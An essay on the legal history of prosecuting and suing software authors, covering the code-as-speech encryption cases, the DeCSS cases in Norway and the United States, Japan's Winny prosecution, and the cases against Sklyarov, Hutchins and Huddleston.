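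*Junger* is therefore the appeals ruling that still stands, and it protects programmers less than the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* did. The government may still be able to control code that counts as speech. If a judge sees the rule as a limit on what software does, the government can win by showing an important interest and a reasonably narrow restriction. If the judge sees it as a permit system for publishing, the rule also needs clear standards, deadlines and court review, which the encryption rules lacked. The same disagreement has resurfaced over whether AI model weights are speech, which is a harder case because people do not read weights as they read source code.

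### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department, which licenses goods that have both civilian and military uses. His order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it does, regardless of any information it might convey. That statement was plainly a response to the argument that the software was speech.

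After the move, the Commerce Department's rules defined "export" to include making encryption software available on the internet to people outside the United States, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. Keane would have had to convince a court that such posting was an export. The government settled that question by regulation less than a year after he dropped the case, and anyone who repeated the 1991 release would have been considerably easier to prosecute.

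The new rules let people export most publicly available software without a licence, but this exception did not cover encryption. Patel found in 1997 that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint too, partly because they singled out encryption. Printed source code remained exempt, although the government reserved the right to control print that a computer could easily scan. Patel's order against the rules was on hold during the appeal, so they stayed in force.

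The government relaxed its encryption export rules on 14 January 2000 after a long struggle with the computer industry, which saw the new regulations as a victory (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). Companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a single government review. People who published source code for anyone to use freely did not need a review, but had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The rules also stated that posting code on the internet for anyone to download did not in itself show that the author knew of a prohibited export, a provision that would have removed most of the case against Zimmermann.

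No court ever decided whether Zimmermann had committed a crime, whether posting a program was an export under the munitions rules, or how far an author is responsible when a friend does the posting. The freedom that programmers gained in 2000 came from a regulation, which the executive branch can change without Congress's approval.

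## The DeCSS cases in Norway and the United States, 1999 to 2004

When the film and electronics industries chose a scrambling system for DVDs in the mid-1990s, American export rules like those Zimmermann faced limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys, which were easy to break. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, published DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling. Norwegian prosecutors tried him twice for unlawful access to data, and both courts acquitted him. American prosecutors charged nobody over DeCSS, but the film industry sued people who had put it on their websites, and won in New York.

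### The scrambling and the program

Anyone can copy a digital film without losing quality, so the studios would not release films on DVD until they had some protection against piracy. The Content Scramble System (CSS) scrambled the film on each disc so that only a player with a secret key could unscramble it. Manufacturers paid a fee for their keys and promised to keep them secret. An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, later ran the licensing. Licensed players did not let viewers copy films. They also enforced regional zones, so a disc bought in New York, where films cost about half as much as in Europe, would not play on a machine bought in Oslo.

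In 1999 no licensed DVD player existed for Linux, a free operating system. Linux programmers publish their source code for others to improve, so they could not promise to keep a decryption key secret. Several were working on their own player.

Johansen built DeCSS on the work of two other programmers. A German programmer known as "the nomad" took the decryption method and a key from a software DVD player made by Xing. Derek Fawcus had written the code that makes a DVD drive release a disc's contents. Johansen combined the two and added a simple Windows interface. The finished program saved an unscrambled copy of a film on the user's hard disk. He published it on 6 October 1999, and by the end of the year hundreds of websites had copies.

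### The charge against Johansen

On 4 January 2000 the Motion Picture Association and the DVD Copy Control Association reported Johansen to Økokrim, the Norwegian authority that investigates and prosecutes economic crime. Investigators searched his home, found several versions of DeCSS, and seized a computer and eight discs of unlicensed software. Økokrim indicted him on 10 May 2002, when he was 18.

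Prosecutors charged Johansen under section 145 of the Penal Code, which began as a law against opening other people's letters and locked boxes. Its second paragraph punished anyone who gained unauthorised access to electronic data by breaking a protection or doing something similar. Prosecutors accused Johansen of doing this himself and of complicity when others did it. They also alleged that he had caused harm, which made the charge more serious. He faced up to two years in prison and a fine, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

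The prosecutors asked for much less than that. They wanted a 90-day prison sentence, suspended for two years, along with forfeiture of the computer and discs and 10,000 kroner in costs.

### Why opening his own discs was lawful

DeCSS bypassed the DVD scrambling, so the case depended on the meaning of "unauthorised". The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) relied on the report of the commission that had drafted the provision. The commission applied the word to the data rather than to where it was stored, and wrote that law and contracts determine which data a person may see. The judges concluded that a person entitled to see data commits no offence by accessing it in a way the producer did not foresee, even by breaking a protection.

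Anyone who buys a legally made film is entitled to watch it. Johansen testified that he had used DeCSS on *The Matrix* and *The Fifth Element* and had bought both in shops. His chat logs showed that he had pirated computer programs, but prosecutors could not prove that he had ever used DeCSS on a pirated film.

On this reading, section 145 did not cover the act the studios feared most, which was buying a disc, unscrambling it and putting the film online. That would infringe copyright, but the buyer would not have gained unauthorised access, because he had paid for the film.

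Norwegian prosecutors, unlike American ones, can appeal an acquittal, and Økokrim did. In December 2003 a panel of three professional and four lay judges, two of them computing experts, heard the case again. The Borgarting Appellate Court also acquitted Johansen, but by a more difficult argument (*The Norwegian DVD case*, 2003). The judges noted that DeCSS left an unscrambled copy on the hard disk, which the scrambling was meant to prevent, so they looked for a rule that made the access lawful. In *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (2004), Rieber-Mohn, a legal scholar at the University of Oslo, took this to mean that Johansen had to establish that his use was lawful.

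The judges relied on section 12 of the Copyright Act, which let people copy published works for private use. According to the government's notes on that section, it would not normally allow someone to copy a whole book. But the judges reasoned that discs scratch easily, so a buyer must be able to copy a film he wants to keep. They gave no weight to the notices on DVD covers that forbade copying, because these were in tiny type and often in a foreign language, and a seller could not in any case cancel a right that the Act gave to buyers.

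Prosecutors also argued that the program came from an unlawful source. Norwegian law allowed people to take a program apart to make another program work with it, if they had a right to use their copy. The nomad had written in a chat on 4 November 1999 that he did not own a legal copy of the Xing player. The appeal judges thought this was weak evidence, since such players were cheap, and noted that Økokrim could have asked the German police to question him. In any case, Johansen had learned of the problem a month after he published DeCSS. The judges did not expect a 15-year-old who had not taken the player apart himself to have studied the rules on doing so.

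The courts also did not treat the keys as data that Johansen had no right to see. The trial court found no evidence that Xing had protected its key. The appeal judges regarded the keys as part of the DVD's protection and focused on whether he had a right to the film.

### Why publishing it was not complicity

The complicity case against Johansen failed first because there was no main crime for him to have aided. An Økokrim investigator testified that he knew of no instance of anyone using DeCSS on an unlawfully obtained film.

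Norwegian law also punishes attempted complicity, even if no one commits the main crime. Both courts cited a book by the legal scholar Erling Johannes Husabø, who discusses sellers of goods such as weapons and medicines. He writes that almost anything can be used to commit a crime, but lawyers agree that makers and sellers are normally not liable if their goods also have lawful uses. DeCSS had lawful uses because people could watch and copy their own discs with it.

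The trial court recognised an exception. In 1996 Norway's Supreme Court had convicted a man for selling legal goods because the way he ran his business showed that they were exclusively for making illegal alcohol. The judges therefore examined Johansen's purpose. He said he wanted to help create a Linux player, but he had written a Windows program and had not installed Linux on his own computers. He explained that he knew too little about Linux to write for it, and that Linux could not yet read the DVD file format. The nomad had also sent his code to Fawcus in the hope that it would lead to a Linux player. But Johansen had wanted DeCSS to be easy for "the average joe", and in one chat he wrote that "we'll be copying dvds in notime when dvd burners drop in $". The court was reluctant to read much into teenage chat and found that prosecutors had not proved a piratical purpose beyond reasonable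 doubt.

The appeal judges took a more favourable view of Johansen, accepting the Linux explanation and pointing to chats in which he criticised piracy. They also thought that large-scale copying was impractical in 1999, since an uncompressed film would take about 12 days to send over a typical fast home connection and a DVD burner cost around 20,000 kroner. They said Johansen must have known that people might misuse the program, but that this did not make him an accomplice.

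On 5 January 2004 Økokrim confirmed that it would not take the case to the Supreme Court (EDRi, *Norway*, 2004). The prosecutor, Inger Marie Sunde, told the Associated Press that the court saw the matter differently from the prosecutors and that they would accept this. Johansen had been a suspect and then a defendant for four years, from the age of 16 to 20. He had nevertheless found work as a programmer by the first verdict.

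### The American ban on tools

In the United States the studios could use a law that Norway did not have. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 added section 1201 to the copyright code, with three separate bans. A person may not:

- get round a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work
- supply tools for getting round such a measure
- supply tools for getting round a measure that protects a copyright owner's rights, for example by preventing copying

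Under US law, supplying a tool for defeating access controls is illegal if the tool meets any one of three conditions: its main purpose is to get round the control, it has little other commercially significant use, or the supplier markets it for that purpose. The supplier's own right to watch the film is no defence, and the ban applies even if nobody has pirated anything. Narrow exceptions cover encryption research and making programs work together, among other things. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some users from the ban on getting round access controls, but not from the bans on supplying tools.

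Copyright owners can sue over violations of section 1201, and wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain are crimes punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence. Most people who posted DeCSS gave it away, which probably explains why none of them faced charges under it. The FBI did arrest Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer sold its software, under the same law in 2001. Researchers who sold nothing still had to worry about lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* gives the example of Edward Felten, a professor who was threatened with liability if he presented his work on the protection of digital music.

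### Universal v. Corley

Eric Corley published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine about weaknesses in computer security. In November 1999 he wrote an article for its website on how programmers had cracked CSS, and included the DeCSS code and links to other sites that carried it. He later compared leaving out the code to printing a story about a picture without the picture.

Eight film studios sued Eric Corley in January 2000. A federal judge in New York, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to take DeCSS down while the case went on. Corley complied but kept his links to it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial without a jury, Kaplan permanently barred him in August 2000 from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001).

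The defence argued, as the defence in Norway later did successfully, that a person who buys a DVD has the copyright owner's permission to view it, so unscrambling it to watch on Linux could not be unlawful. The judges answered that section 1201 protects people who have permission to *decrypt* the disc, which the studios had not given buyers. Kaplan had already dismissed the Linux purpose as irrelevant and rejected the claim that CSS was too weak to count as an effective control.

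Corley's main defence was the First Amendment. The appeals court agreed with *Junger* that code is speech, but rejected the comparison between a program and a recipe. A cook has to understand a recipe and choose to follow it, while a user can run DeCSS with one click and without understanding any of it. The court therefore held that the First Amendment fully protects what code conveys to a human reader, but that the government can regulate what the code makes a computer do.

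The ban on DeCSS was aimed only at the program's function, so the judges applied the lenient test from *Karn* and *Junger*. They found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films, and that this interest was unrelated to suppressing ideas. They also found that the order did not restrict much more speech than necessary, since nobody had suggested a way to publish the readable part of DeCSS without releasing a working tool. The judges compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

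*Corley* showed how easily the government could pass that test. Kaplan's reasoning on causation, which the appeals court quoted at length, was particularly unfavourable to authors. He wrote that once somebody releases a program that can defeat an access control, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. The Norwegian courts asked for evidence that somebody had done so. The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Kaplan found that sending a film over fast university networks could take between three minutes and six hours, and he expected such connections to spread.

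Kaplan was more concerned about restricting links, because website owners might stop linking to anything that could contain DeCSS. He allowed an order against a link only on clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld the order without deciding whether the test had to be so strict, and held that no intent to cause harm was necessary. The judges conceded that the case presented "two unattractive alternatives", restricting some communication or tolerating some unlawful decryption, and left the choice to Congress.

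### DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner

In California, the DVD Copy Control Association relied instead on the state's trade secret law. On 27 December 1999 it sued every website operator it could identify, claiming that DeCSS contained secrets that Johansen had obtained improperly. Protesters handed out copies of the code outside the courthouse and made T-shirts with parts of it printed on the back. In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing the code but let them keep their links.

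Only one of the defendants, Andrew Bunner, appealed the order. Bunner, a part-time Linux user, had found DeCSS through an online forum and posted it because he thought other Linux users would want it. An appeals court sided with him on free speech grounds, but the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). The justices agreed that code is speech, but held that the order protected property and did not target any message. They also thought that the technical details of CSS added nothing to public debate about copy protection. They assumed that the trial judge had applied trade secret law correctly and sent the case back for the appeals court to check.

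In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal lifted an order against Bunner, who had posted DeCSS online, as an unlawful restraint on speech. The association had no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted his copy. Hundreds of sites had posted the program by the time the association sued, and a court order could not protect information that was no longer secret. The judges also saw very little evidence that anyone had obtained the secret improperly, since reverse engineering is not improper in itself under California law. The association had tried to drop the case before the ruling, but the judges decided it anyway because the issue was likely to come up again.

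Wide distribution therefore helped Bunner but not Corley. Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret, while section 1201 applies no matter how many copies of a tool are circulating. Kaplan knew that DeCSS was all over the internet when he issued his order, and he justified the order partly as a warning to others.

### Why the outcomes differed, and the Norwegian law of 2005

Norwegian prosecutors had to rely on a law against breaking into other people's data, but the data Johansen accessed were on discs he had bought. The American studios relied on section 1201, which banned the tool itself. Norway had no such ban in 1999. The studios' case was also civil, so they did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they sought a court order rather than a punishment. Johansen might not have been convicted in the United States either, because he gave the program away and prosecutors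 would have struggled to show the financial gain required for a conviction.

Norway soon had such a law. It is outside the European Union but adopts many of its rules, including a 2001 copyright directive that required countries to protect technical measures. In *Verdict in DVD Case*, a summary of the first acquittal, Lenda (2003) warned that the result might be different under newer legislation. Norway's law came into force on 1 July 2005. It banned getting round technical measures that control the copying or publication of a work and, as the directive required, supplying tools for doing so.

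According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the government's proposal did not protect measures that only control private enjoyment, such as DVD zones. Rieber-Mohn recalled in *Rettsvern mot omgåelse av DRM-teknologi* that the bill caused a public debate that was unusual for copyright law. Parliament then widened an exception for people who get round a protection to enjoy lawfully acquired works on "relevant user equipment", extending it against the ministry's wishes to people who copy their CDs to mp3 players.

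A Norwegian who unscrambled his own DVD to watch it therefore still had a good defence. But the text that Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, considered in 2005 also changed section 12 of the Copyright Act, on which the appeal judges had relied to acquit Johansen. The revised section no longer allowed private copies made by bypassing technical protection, unless the copying was necessary for such viewing. Anyone who published DeCSS in Norway after July 2005 would have lost most of Johansen's defence and would probably have broken the new ban on supplying circumvention tools.

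## The author of the Winny file-sharing program, Japan, 2004 to 2011

Japanese police arrested Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, in May 2004, after catching two people who had used his file-sharing program, Winny, to put games and films online without permission. Norwegian prosecutors, by contrast, had lost their complicity case against Johansen partly because they knew of nobody who had used DeCSS on a pirated film. Kaneko had offered Winny to anyone and told users not to break the law with it, so prosecutors had to show that a programmer can be an accomplice to strangers who misuse a general-purpose program. A court in Kyoto convicted him in 2006, and a higher court in Osaka acquitted him in 2009. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011, but under its test a court could still convict an author who knew more than Kaneko did.

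### The program and the two users

Winny let people exchange files directly between their computers, without a central server. It passed files through other users' machines, which made their source hard to trace. It also offered whatever a user downloaded to everyone else on the network. This mattered legally because downloading a pirated film for private use was not yet illegal in Japan, but making it available to the public was a crime.

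The main source for the facts is the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011). Kaneko began writing Winny on 1 April 2002 to find out whether a file-sharing program could be both anonymous and efficient. He put a free trial version on his website on 6 May and kept releasing new versions as users commented on them. In the spring of 2003 he started Winny 2, which he intended as a large message board with no central server, but it kept almost all the file-sharing functions. His website carried a notice asking people not to exchange illegal files.

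In September 2003 one user offered 25 video games through Winny 2 and another offered two films. Kyoto police arrested both on 27 November and searched Kaneko's home, according to Matsunawa's *Winny裁判(著作権侵害幇助事件)について* (2009). He soon took Winny off his website. Police arrested him on 10 May 2004, and prosecutors charged him at the end of the month with aiding the two users' infringement. He got bail in June, and his trial began in September, according to TorrentFreak's *File-Sharing App Creator Not Guilty of Copyright Infringement*.

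The two users' offence carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to three million yen. Kaneko's lawyers argued that the Copyright Act already had its own offence for people who supply certain tools, so legislators could not have meant the general law of complicity to cover other suppliers of technology. They also argued that a person can aid only a specific person. The Kyoto and Osaka courts both rejected these arguments, according to *幇助犯における「線引き」の問題について* (Toyota, 2012), a criminal law professor's article on where to draw the line for accomplices. The remaining argument was that Winny was neutral.

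### Conviction in Kyoto and acquittal in Osaka

The Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko on 13 December 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen, about £6,500 at the time. This was the largest fine available, because Japanese law halves the maximum penalty for an accomplice, but the judges declined to imprison him. He was the first software developer in Japan to be charged over what users did with a program, according to The Japan Times' *File share developer appeals penalty* (2009).

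The Kyoto judges accepted that the technology was neutral and that it would be wrong to punish everyone who supplies such technology. They thought guilt depended on how people were actually using the program, what the supplier knew about this, and his attitude when he supplied it. They found that a considerable share of the files on networks like Winny were copyrighted and that Winny had a reputation as a safe way to infringe. They held that Kaneko knew this and accepted it because he hoped a new business model would result.

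In a statement that day, translated in *Winny comments from Shinji Yamane and Isamu Kaneko* (Ito, 2006), Kaneko pointed out that he had repeatedly warned users, both when he released Winny and on online forums. He feared that the vague possibility of becoming accomplices would lead other developers to avoid useful work.

Both sides appealed, with prosecutors seeking a heavier sentence. The Osaka High Court acquitted Kaneko on 8 October 2009. Its judges criticised the Kyoto ruling for not making clear how to establish the pattern of use at release, or what share of that use had to be unlawful for guilt. They held that a neutral program's author is an accomplice only if he offers it online while recommending that people use it solely or mainly for crime. Kaneko had known that somebody would probably infringe copyright, but he had not recommended it. This rule was easy to apply, but it would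 have protected any author who did not recommend criminal use, however much he knew about it. Prosecutors appealed again.

### The Supreme Court's test

On 19 December 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to one but rejected the Osaka court's rule, because nothing in the Penal Code limits complicity to people who recommend a crime. In Japan, a person is ordinarily an accomplice if he makes another's crime easier, "perceives and accepts" that he is doing so, and the other person commits the crime. He need not want the crime to happen. Under that rule alone, Kaneko would have been at serious risk of conviction, since he knew that some users would infringe copyright.

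The majority therefore set a higher threshold for software with both lawful and unlawful uses. They regarded free release of an unfinished program, followed by improvements based on users' comments, as a reasonable way to develop software, and they did not want to deter it. A general possibility of misuse is not enough, even if the author knows of it and somebody does misuse the program. The author is an accomplice only in one of these situations:

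- He releases the program while perceiving and accepting "a specific and immediate risk of copyright infringement", and that infringement then takes place.
- It is highly probable, given the nature of the program, how people actually use it and how he supplies it, that "a wide range of persons" who obtain it will use it to infringe, "to a level where their use cannot be tolerated as exceptional". He perceives and accepts that high probability when he releases the program, and somebody then infringes with it.

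The quoted words come from the court's provisional English translation, which is misleading in places. It joins the two situations with "and", as if prosecutors had to prove both. The Japanese text makes them alternatives, as both Toyota and Itayama (2026) read it, the latter in *再論 Winny事件*, an article in a Kyushu University student law journal. The judges' reasoning confirms this. They found it obvious that Kaneko had not known of any specific infringement about to happen, but still considered the other situation, which would have been pointless if both were necessary. The Japanese also has no word for "wide". It refers to a range of users that cannot be called exceptional, which could be much smaller than a wide range.

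### What Kaneko knew about the 40 percent

Nobody had reliable figures for how people used Winny in September 2003, but the majority presumed from the available evidence that about 40 percent of the files on the network were copyrighted works shared without permission. Since Winny was also convenient for infringers and Kaneko gave it to everyone without restriction, the judges concluded that the objective half of the test was met, and his defence succeeded only on the mental element.

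Prosecutors had three main facts to show what he knew:

- He announced and discussed Winny in an online thread where many of the people commenting seemed likely to use it for infringement.
- He read magazines that described Winny as a way to infringe without getting caught.
- He downloaded a large number of files from the network that were presumably copyrighted.

The majority agreed that Kaneko knew some users were infringing and that their number was growing, but found too little evidence that he knew how widespread the infringement had become. The thread also included people who opposed illegal use, and Kaneko had reminded testers there that distributing other people's work without permission was against the law. The magazine stories did not accurately describe how people used Winny, and his own downloads told him little about the network as a whole. He seemed mainly interested in whether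 the technology would work. He had also designed Winny 2 so that others could easily identify the internet address of anyone who started a discussion on its message board, which suggests that hiding infringers was not his only concern.

The majority reasoned loosely when they considered what Kaneko knew, because they treated the 40 percent as a share of users when it was a share of files. The test concerns the share of people who would infringe, and a minority of heavy users could have supplied most of the pirated files.

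Justice Takehiko Otani dissented. He agreed with most of the majority's test but thought Kaneko met all of it. In one survey of 1.2 million file entries, about 40 percent were exact copies of commercial works. In another, of about 20,000, half were copyrighted videos, music or games, and users were probably sharing 90 percent of those without permission. Other surveys suggested that roughly 300,000 people used Winny as their main file-sharing program. Some of the data came from 2006, so Otani allowed for growth since 2003, but he still thought the infringement was far from exceptional. Otani thought Kaneko did not need to know the percentage if he could see from the thread, the magazines and his own downloads that misuse was widespread.

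Otani also treated the warnings as evidence against Kaneko. He reasoned that they showed Kaneko had seen the risk, yet Kaneko kept supplying the program without doing anything else to prevent misuse. The "US only" label on PGP could similarly have been evidence for or against its developer. But a warning shows only that its author expects some misuse, and this case depended on how much misuse Kaneko expected, so the warnings were weak evidence for either side.

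Otani would have convicted Kaneko, but he thought the authorities had acted too hastily because no copyright owner had complained to Kaneko before police began investigating. The lawyer Hideo Ogura disagreed in *ウィニー（Winny）事件最高裁決定* (2012). Kaneko had published Winny anonymously, so copyright owners could neither warn nor sue him, and Japanese law gave them no way to identify him. Ogura would have preferred a civil case if Kaneko had given his name.

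### What the prosecution did to Winny and its author

People kept using Winny after the prosecution ended Kaneko's work on it. The program had around half a million users in 2006, according to The Register's *Winny P2P author convicted* (2006), and was still Japan's leading file-sharing program in October 2009, according to The Japan Times' *File sharing handle Winny at your own risk* (2009).

Those users had a program that nobody was maintaining. Viruses that spread through Winny had begun to copy private files from infected computers onto the network, where nobody could get them back. In March 2004 the viruses exposed confidential documents of the Kyoto police, the force that was about to arrest Kaneko. Shinzo Abe, then the government's chief spokesman, later told the public that the surest protection against leaks was not to use Winny, according to M&Online's *事件を真正面から描く*.

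In April 2006, while Kaneko was on trial, researchers disclosed a flaw in Winny. His entry in the official notice, JVN's *Information from Isamu Kaneko* (2006), lists the program simply as "Vulnerable". In August 2010, another notice described a flaw that could draw users' computers into attacks on other machines. The only remedy it offered was to stop using Winny, according to Secualive's *Winny におけるノード情報の処理に関する脆弱性* (2010). Any fix would have required a new release, and prosecutors had charged Kaneko with releasing new versions.

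Kaneko was 33 when police arrested him and 41 when the case ended. He was a research assistant at the University of Tokyo until the arrest. Asiajin reported that supporters, many of them anonymous, gave 16 million yen to a fund for him. During the trial he published a book about Winny's technology. He died of a heart attack at 42, about a year and a half after the final ruling.

In 2007 a working group at the WIDE Project, a Japanese internet research organisation, drafted a manifesto rejecting the Kyoto verdict on the ground that it took away engineers' freedom to create (reproduced in WIDE Project, *ネットワークおよびソフトウェア技術者・研究者連盟*). One of Kaneko's lawyers, Toshimitsu Dan, later gave engineers a talk on Winny and more recent prosecutions. Near the start of his slides (Dan 2019, *エンジニアのための法律講座(防備編)*), he gives his conclusion, which is to say nothing and call a lawyer. In 2024 the Japan Federation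 of Bar Associations screened a film about the case to campaign for the recording of all interrogations. In its notice (日弁連, *Winny上映会*), the federation complained that police questioning had not changed in 20 years and that officers still recorded very little of it.

### Where the test would convict

Ogura called the ruling a draw, because Kaneko had been acquitted for not knowing facts that he learned at the trial. If Kaneko had then released a new version of Winny, he would probably have been guilty, unless he had changed it so much that people used it differently. Ogura also thought copyright owners would probably win a claim for damages against him, since a civil court can hold a person liable for negligence.

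The same reasoning applies to an author who collects usage data, sees that a large share of users are infringing and releases an update anyway. A warning on the website would not protect her from liability, because the test does not require her to want the infringement. An author can also be guilty if only one user misuses the program. If a user tells her he will upload a pirated film tonight once she fixes a bug, and she sends him the fix, she has accepted a specific crime that is about to happen.

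The threshold for large-scale misuse is less certain. Toyota reports that commentators do not read "exceptional" as a fixed percentage. It depends on the program and how the author supplies it, as well as on the number of infringers. Some commentators think anything more than a tiny minority is enough. Toyota would require that supplying the tool has become the centre of the danger, a stricter standard that he thought Winny's 40 percent still met. He would apply the test to any tool with lawful and criminal uses that someone offers to the public, not just to new software.

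The share of Winny users who infringed did not change how much the program helped the man who uploaded 25 games. Toyota argues that the share still matters because an author who offers a tool to everyone at once makes a single decision about all of them, so a court has to weigh the danger across the whole group. Ogura would instead compare the program with similar tools. He points out that people commit more infringements over the internet than they ever did over Winny, yet nobody wants to prosecute internet providers for that. He would convict only if the author knew that particular features made infringement significantly more likely than on a standard program of the same kind, and kept those features.

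Ogura also criticized how the ruling treats knowledge. Developers do not usually survey how many of their users break the law, so he thought it too generous to require knowledge of a figure like 40 percent, but too harsh to convict based on magazine articles and forum posts. Under the majority's approach, an author who never measures misuse is safer from conviction than one who does. Itayama broadly supports the ruling but concedes that the standard is still vague and that it is hard to tell whether an author knew misuse was more than exceptional.

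## Arrests of security researchers and malware authors

The Japanese judges in the Winny case had to infer what Kaneko knew about his users from magazines and forum threads. American prosecutors had much better evidence against Marcus Hutchins and Taylor Huddleston, who had discussed their software in online chats with people who used it for crime. Both men pleaded guilty. Prosecutors had no such evidence against Dmitry Sklyarov, whom the FBI arrested in 2001 after he gave a talk about e-book security. They dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer.

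### Dmitry Sklyarov and ElcomSoft

Sklyarov was a programmer at ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sold software for recovering lost passwords. He helped write its Advanced eBook Processor, which turned books in Adobe's protected format into ordinary files that the owner could copy, print or have a computer read aloud. The program was legal in Russia, and ElcomSoft sold it online through an American payment company.

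In July 2001 Sklyarov went to Las Vegas to speak about weaknesses in e-book protection at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference. Adobe had complained to the FBI, and agents arrested him on 16 July as he was about to fly home. A court ordered him held without bail and sent to Northern California, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2001) announced that day.

Prosecutors charged Sklyarov with conspiracy and with supplying a tool for getting round copyright protection, not for giving his talk. They used the same 1998 law that the film studios had used against Corley. It was the first indictment under that law, according to a Justice Department release reproduced in Linux Today's *Department of Justice on Sklyarov/Elcom Indictment*. ElcomSoft sold its program, which exposed Sklyarov to criminal penalties that people who gave DeCSS away did not face. He could have received five years in prison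 and a $500,000 fine, according to Bergstein's *Copyright violation charges to be dropped against Russian computer programmer* (2001).

After negotiations with the EFF, Adobe announced on 20 July, days after the arrest, that it no longer wanted Sklyarov prosecuted. But a company that reports a crime cannot call off the prosecution. Sklyarov spent three weeks in jail, and after his release on 6 August he had to stay in California. A grand jury indicted him more than five weeks after Adobe's announcement.

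On 13 December 2001, five months after his arrest, prosecutors agreed to let Dmitry Sklyarov go home. He had to testify in the case against ElcomSoft if either side called him, and to report regularly by telephone. According to the EFF, the government would dismiss the charges after a year or at the end of the ElcomSoft case, whichever came later, provided that he broke no laws.

ElcomSoft went to trial a year later. The judge, Ronald Whyte, had already rejected its argument that buyers could use the program lawfully, because Congress had banned such tools whatever the buyer did with them. The crime required wilfulness, so Whyte told the jurors to convict only if ElcomSoft knew it was breaking the law. On 17 December 2002 they acquitted it on every count. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law.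 It probably helped that ElcomSoft had sold the program openly, under its own name, from a country that allowed it.

### Marcus Hutchins

Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a program that spread around the world locking people's computers and demanding payment. He had found an unused web address in its code and registered it, which turned out to switch the program off. FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas on 2 August, at the end of a trip to the conference where Sklyarov had spoken.

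The charges against Hutchins concerned two programs, UPAS Kit and Kronos, that hid on a victim's computer and recorded passwords and banking details. They were unrelated to WannaCry. Hutchins had written UPAS Kit by July 2012, when he was 18. Prosecutors eventually brought ten counts against him, including one for lying to the agents who questioned him after his arrest.

Hutchins pleaded guilty to two of the charges in 2019. According to the statement of facts attached to his plea agreement, he wrote the code, a partner known as "Vinny" advertised and sold it, and they split the profits. Kronos sold for up to $3,000 a copy. Hutchins hoped to make $100,000 a year from it, but by November 2014 he had earned only $8,000 from five sales. He was prosecuted in Milwaukee, though he lived in England, because one FBI informant in Wisconsin had bought UPAS Kit for $1,500 in 2012 and another had bought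 Kronos for $2,000 in 2015.

The worst evidence against Hutchins came from his chats with a man in California who he knew was breaking into shop payment terminals and cash machines. Hutchins sent the man a copy of Kronos in February 2015 and helped him get it working. When the man suggested Hutchins sell Kronos on his own, Hutchins refused because it was "too risky". He also told the man he hoped nobody else knew he had written it.

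The *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2019) lists what the government would have had to prove on the two counts. One was conspiracy, which required that Hutchins had knowingly joined a criminal plan and meant to advance it. The other was advertising a device mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications, an offence that Congress had originally aimed at wiretapping equipment. For that count, the government would have had to prove only that he knew "or had reason to know" what the device was mainly useful for, so a seller who should have realised this is guilty even if he did not.

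The plea left undecided the broader question of whether making and selling malware is a crime in itself. Orin Kerr, a law professor, had written in 2017 that the answer was unclear, and he called the government's theory fairly aggressive. The CFAA's most serious damage offence requires an intent to cause damage, and a seller can argue that he wanted only the money. Hutchins would have struggled to make that argument, given what he wrote to the man in California, but someone who sold the same program to strangers and asked no questions might have a stronger case.

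Each count carried up to five years in prison (Krebs on Security, 2019). Under the plea agreement's sentencing calculations, a first offender would have faced between about eight and 33 months, depending mainly on the financial loss the judge attributed to him. On 26 July 2019, Judge J.P. Stadtmueller sentenced Hutchins to a year of supervised release, with no further time in custody. Stadtmueller thought that the virus Hutchins had stopped was far more damaging than the malware he had written (Associated Press, 2019). He also gave Hutchins credit for accepting responsibility and for having "turned the corner" years earlier (Moreno, 2019, *No prison for British cyber expert in malware case*). He waived the fines because Hutchins could not pay them (Courthouse News).

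Hutchins spent only a few days in jail, but he could not go home for almost two years.

### Taylor Huddleston

Huddleston, a high-school dropout from Arkansas, wrote two programs and sold them on HackForums, a popular website with sections on hacking, games and coding. NanoCore, which he first offered in January 2013 and sold for $25, let a person control a Windows computer remotely. It could record keystrokes, collect stored passwords and turn on the webcam. Net Seal was a licensing system that let software sellers shut off copies that people had pirated or bought with stolen accounts.

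Prosecutors charged Huddleston with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting his customers' intrusions, but nobody accused him of breaking into a computer himself. Before his trial date, he gave his account in The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*. He said he had meant NanoCore for school technicians, support firms and worried parents. He told buyers that it was not malware, and he used Net Seal to cut off people he caught hacking with it. When he saw YouTube tutorials on infecting people with NanoCore, he made the program display the user's licence number so that he could trace the copies in the videos. He also removed the password and keystroke features, which annoyed his customers.

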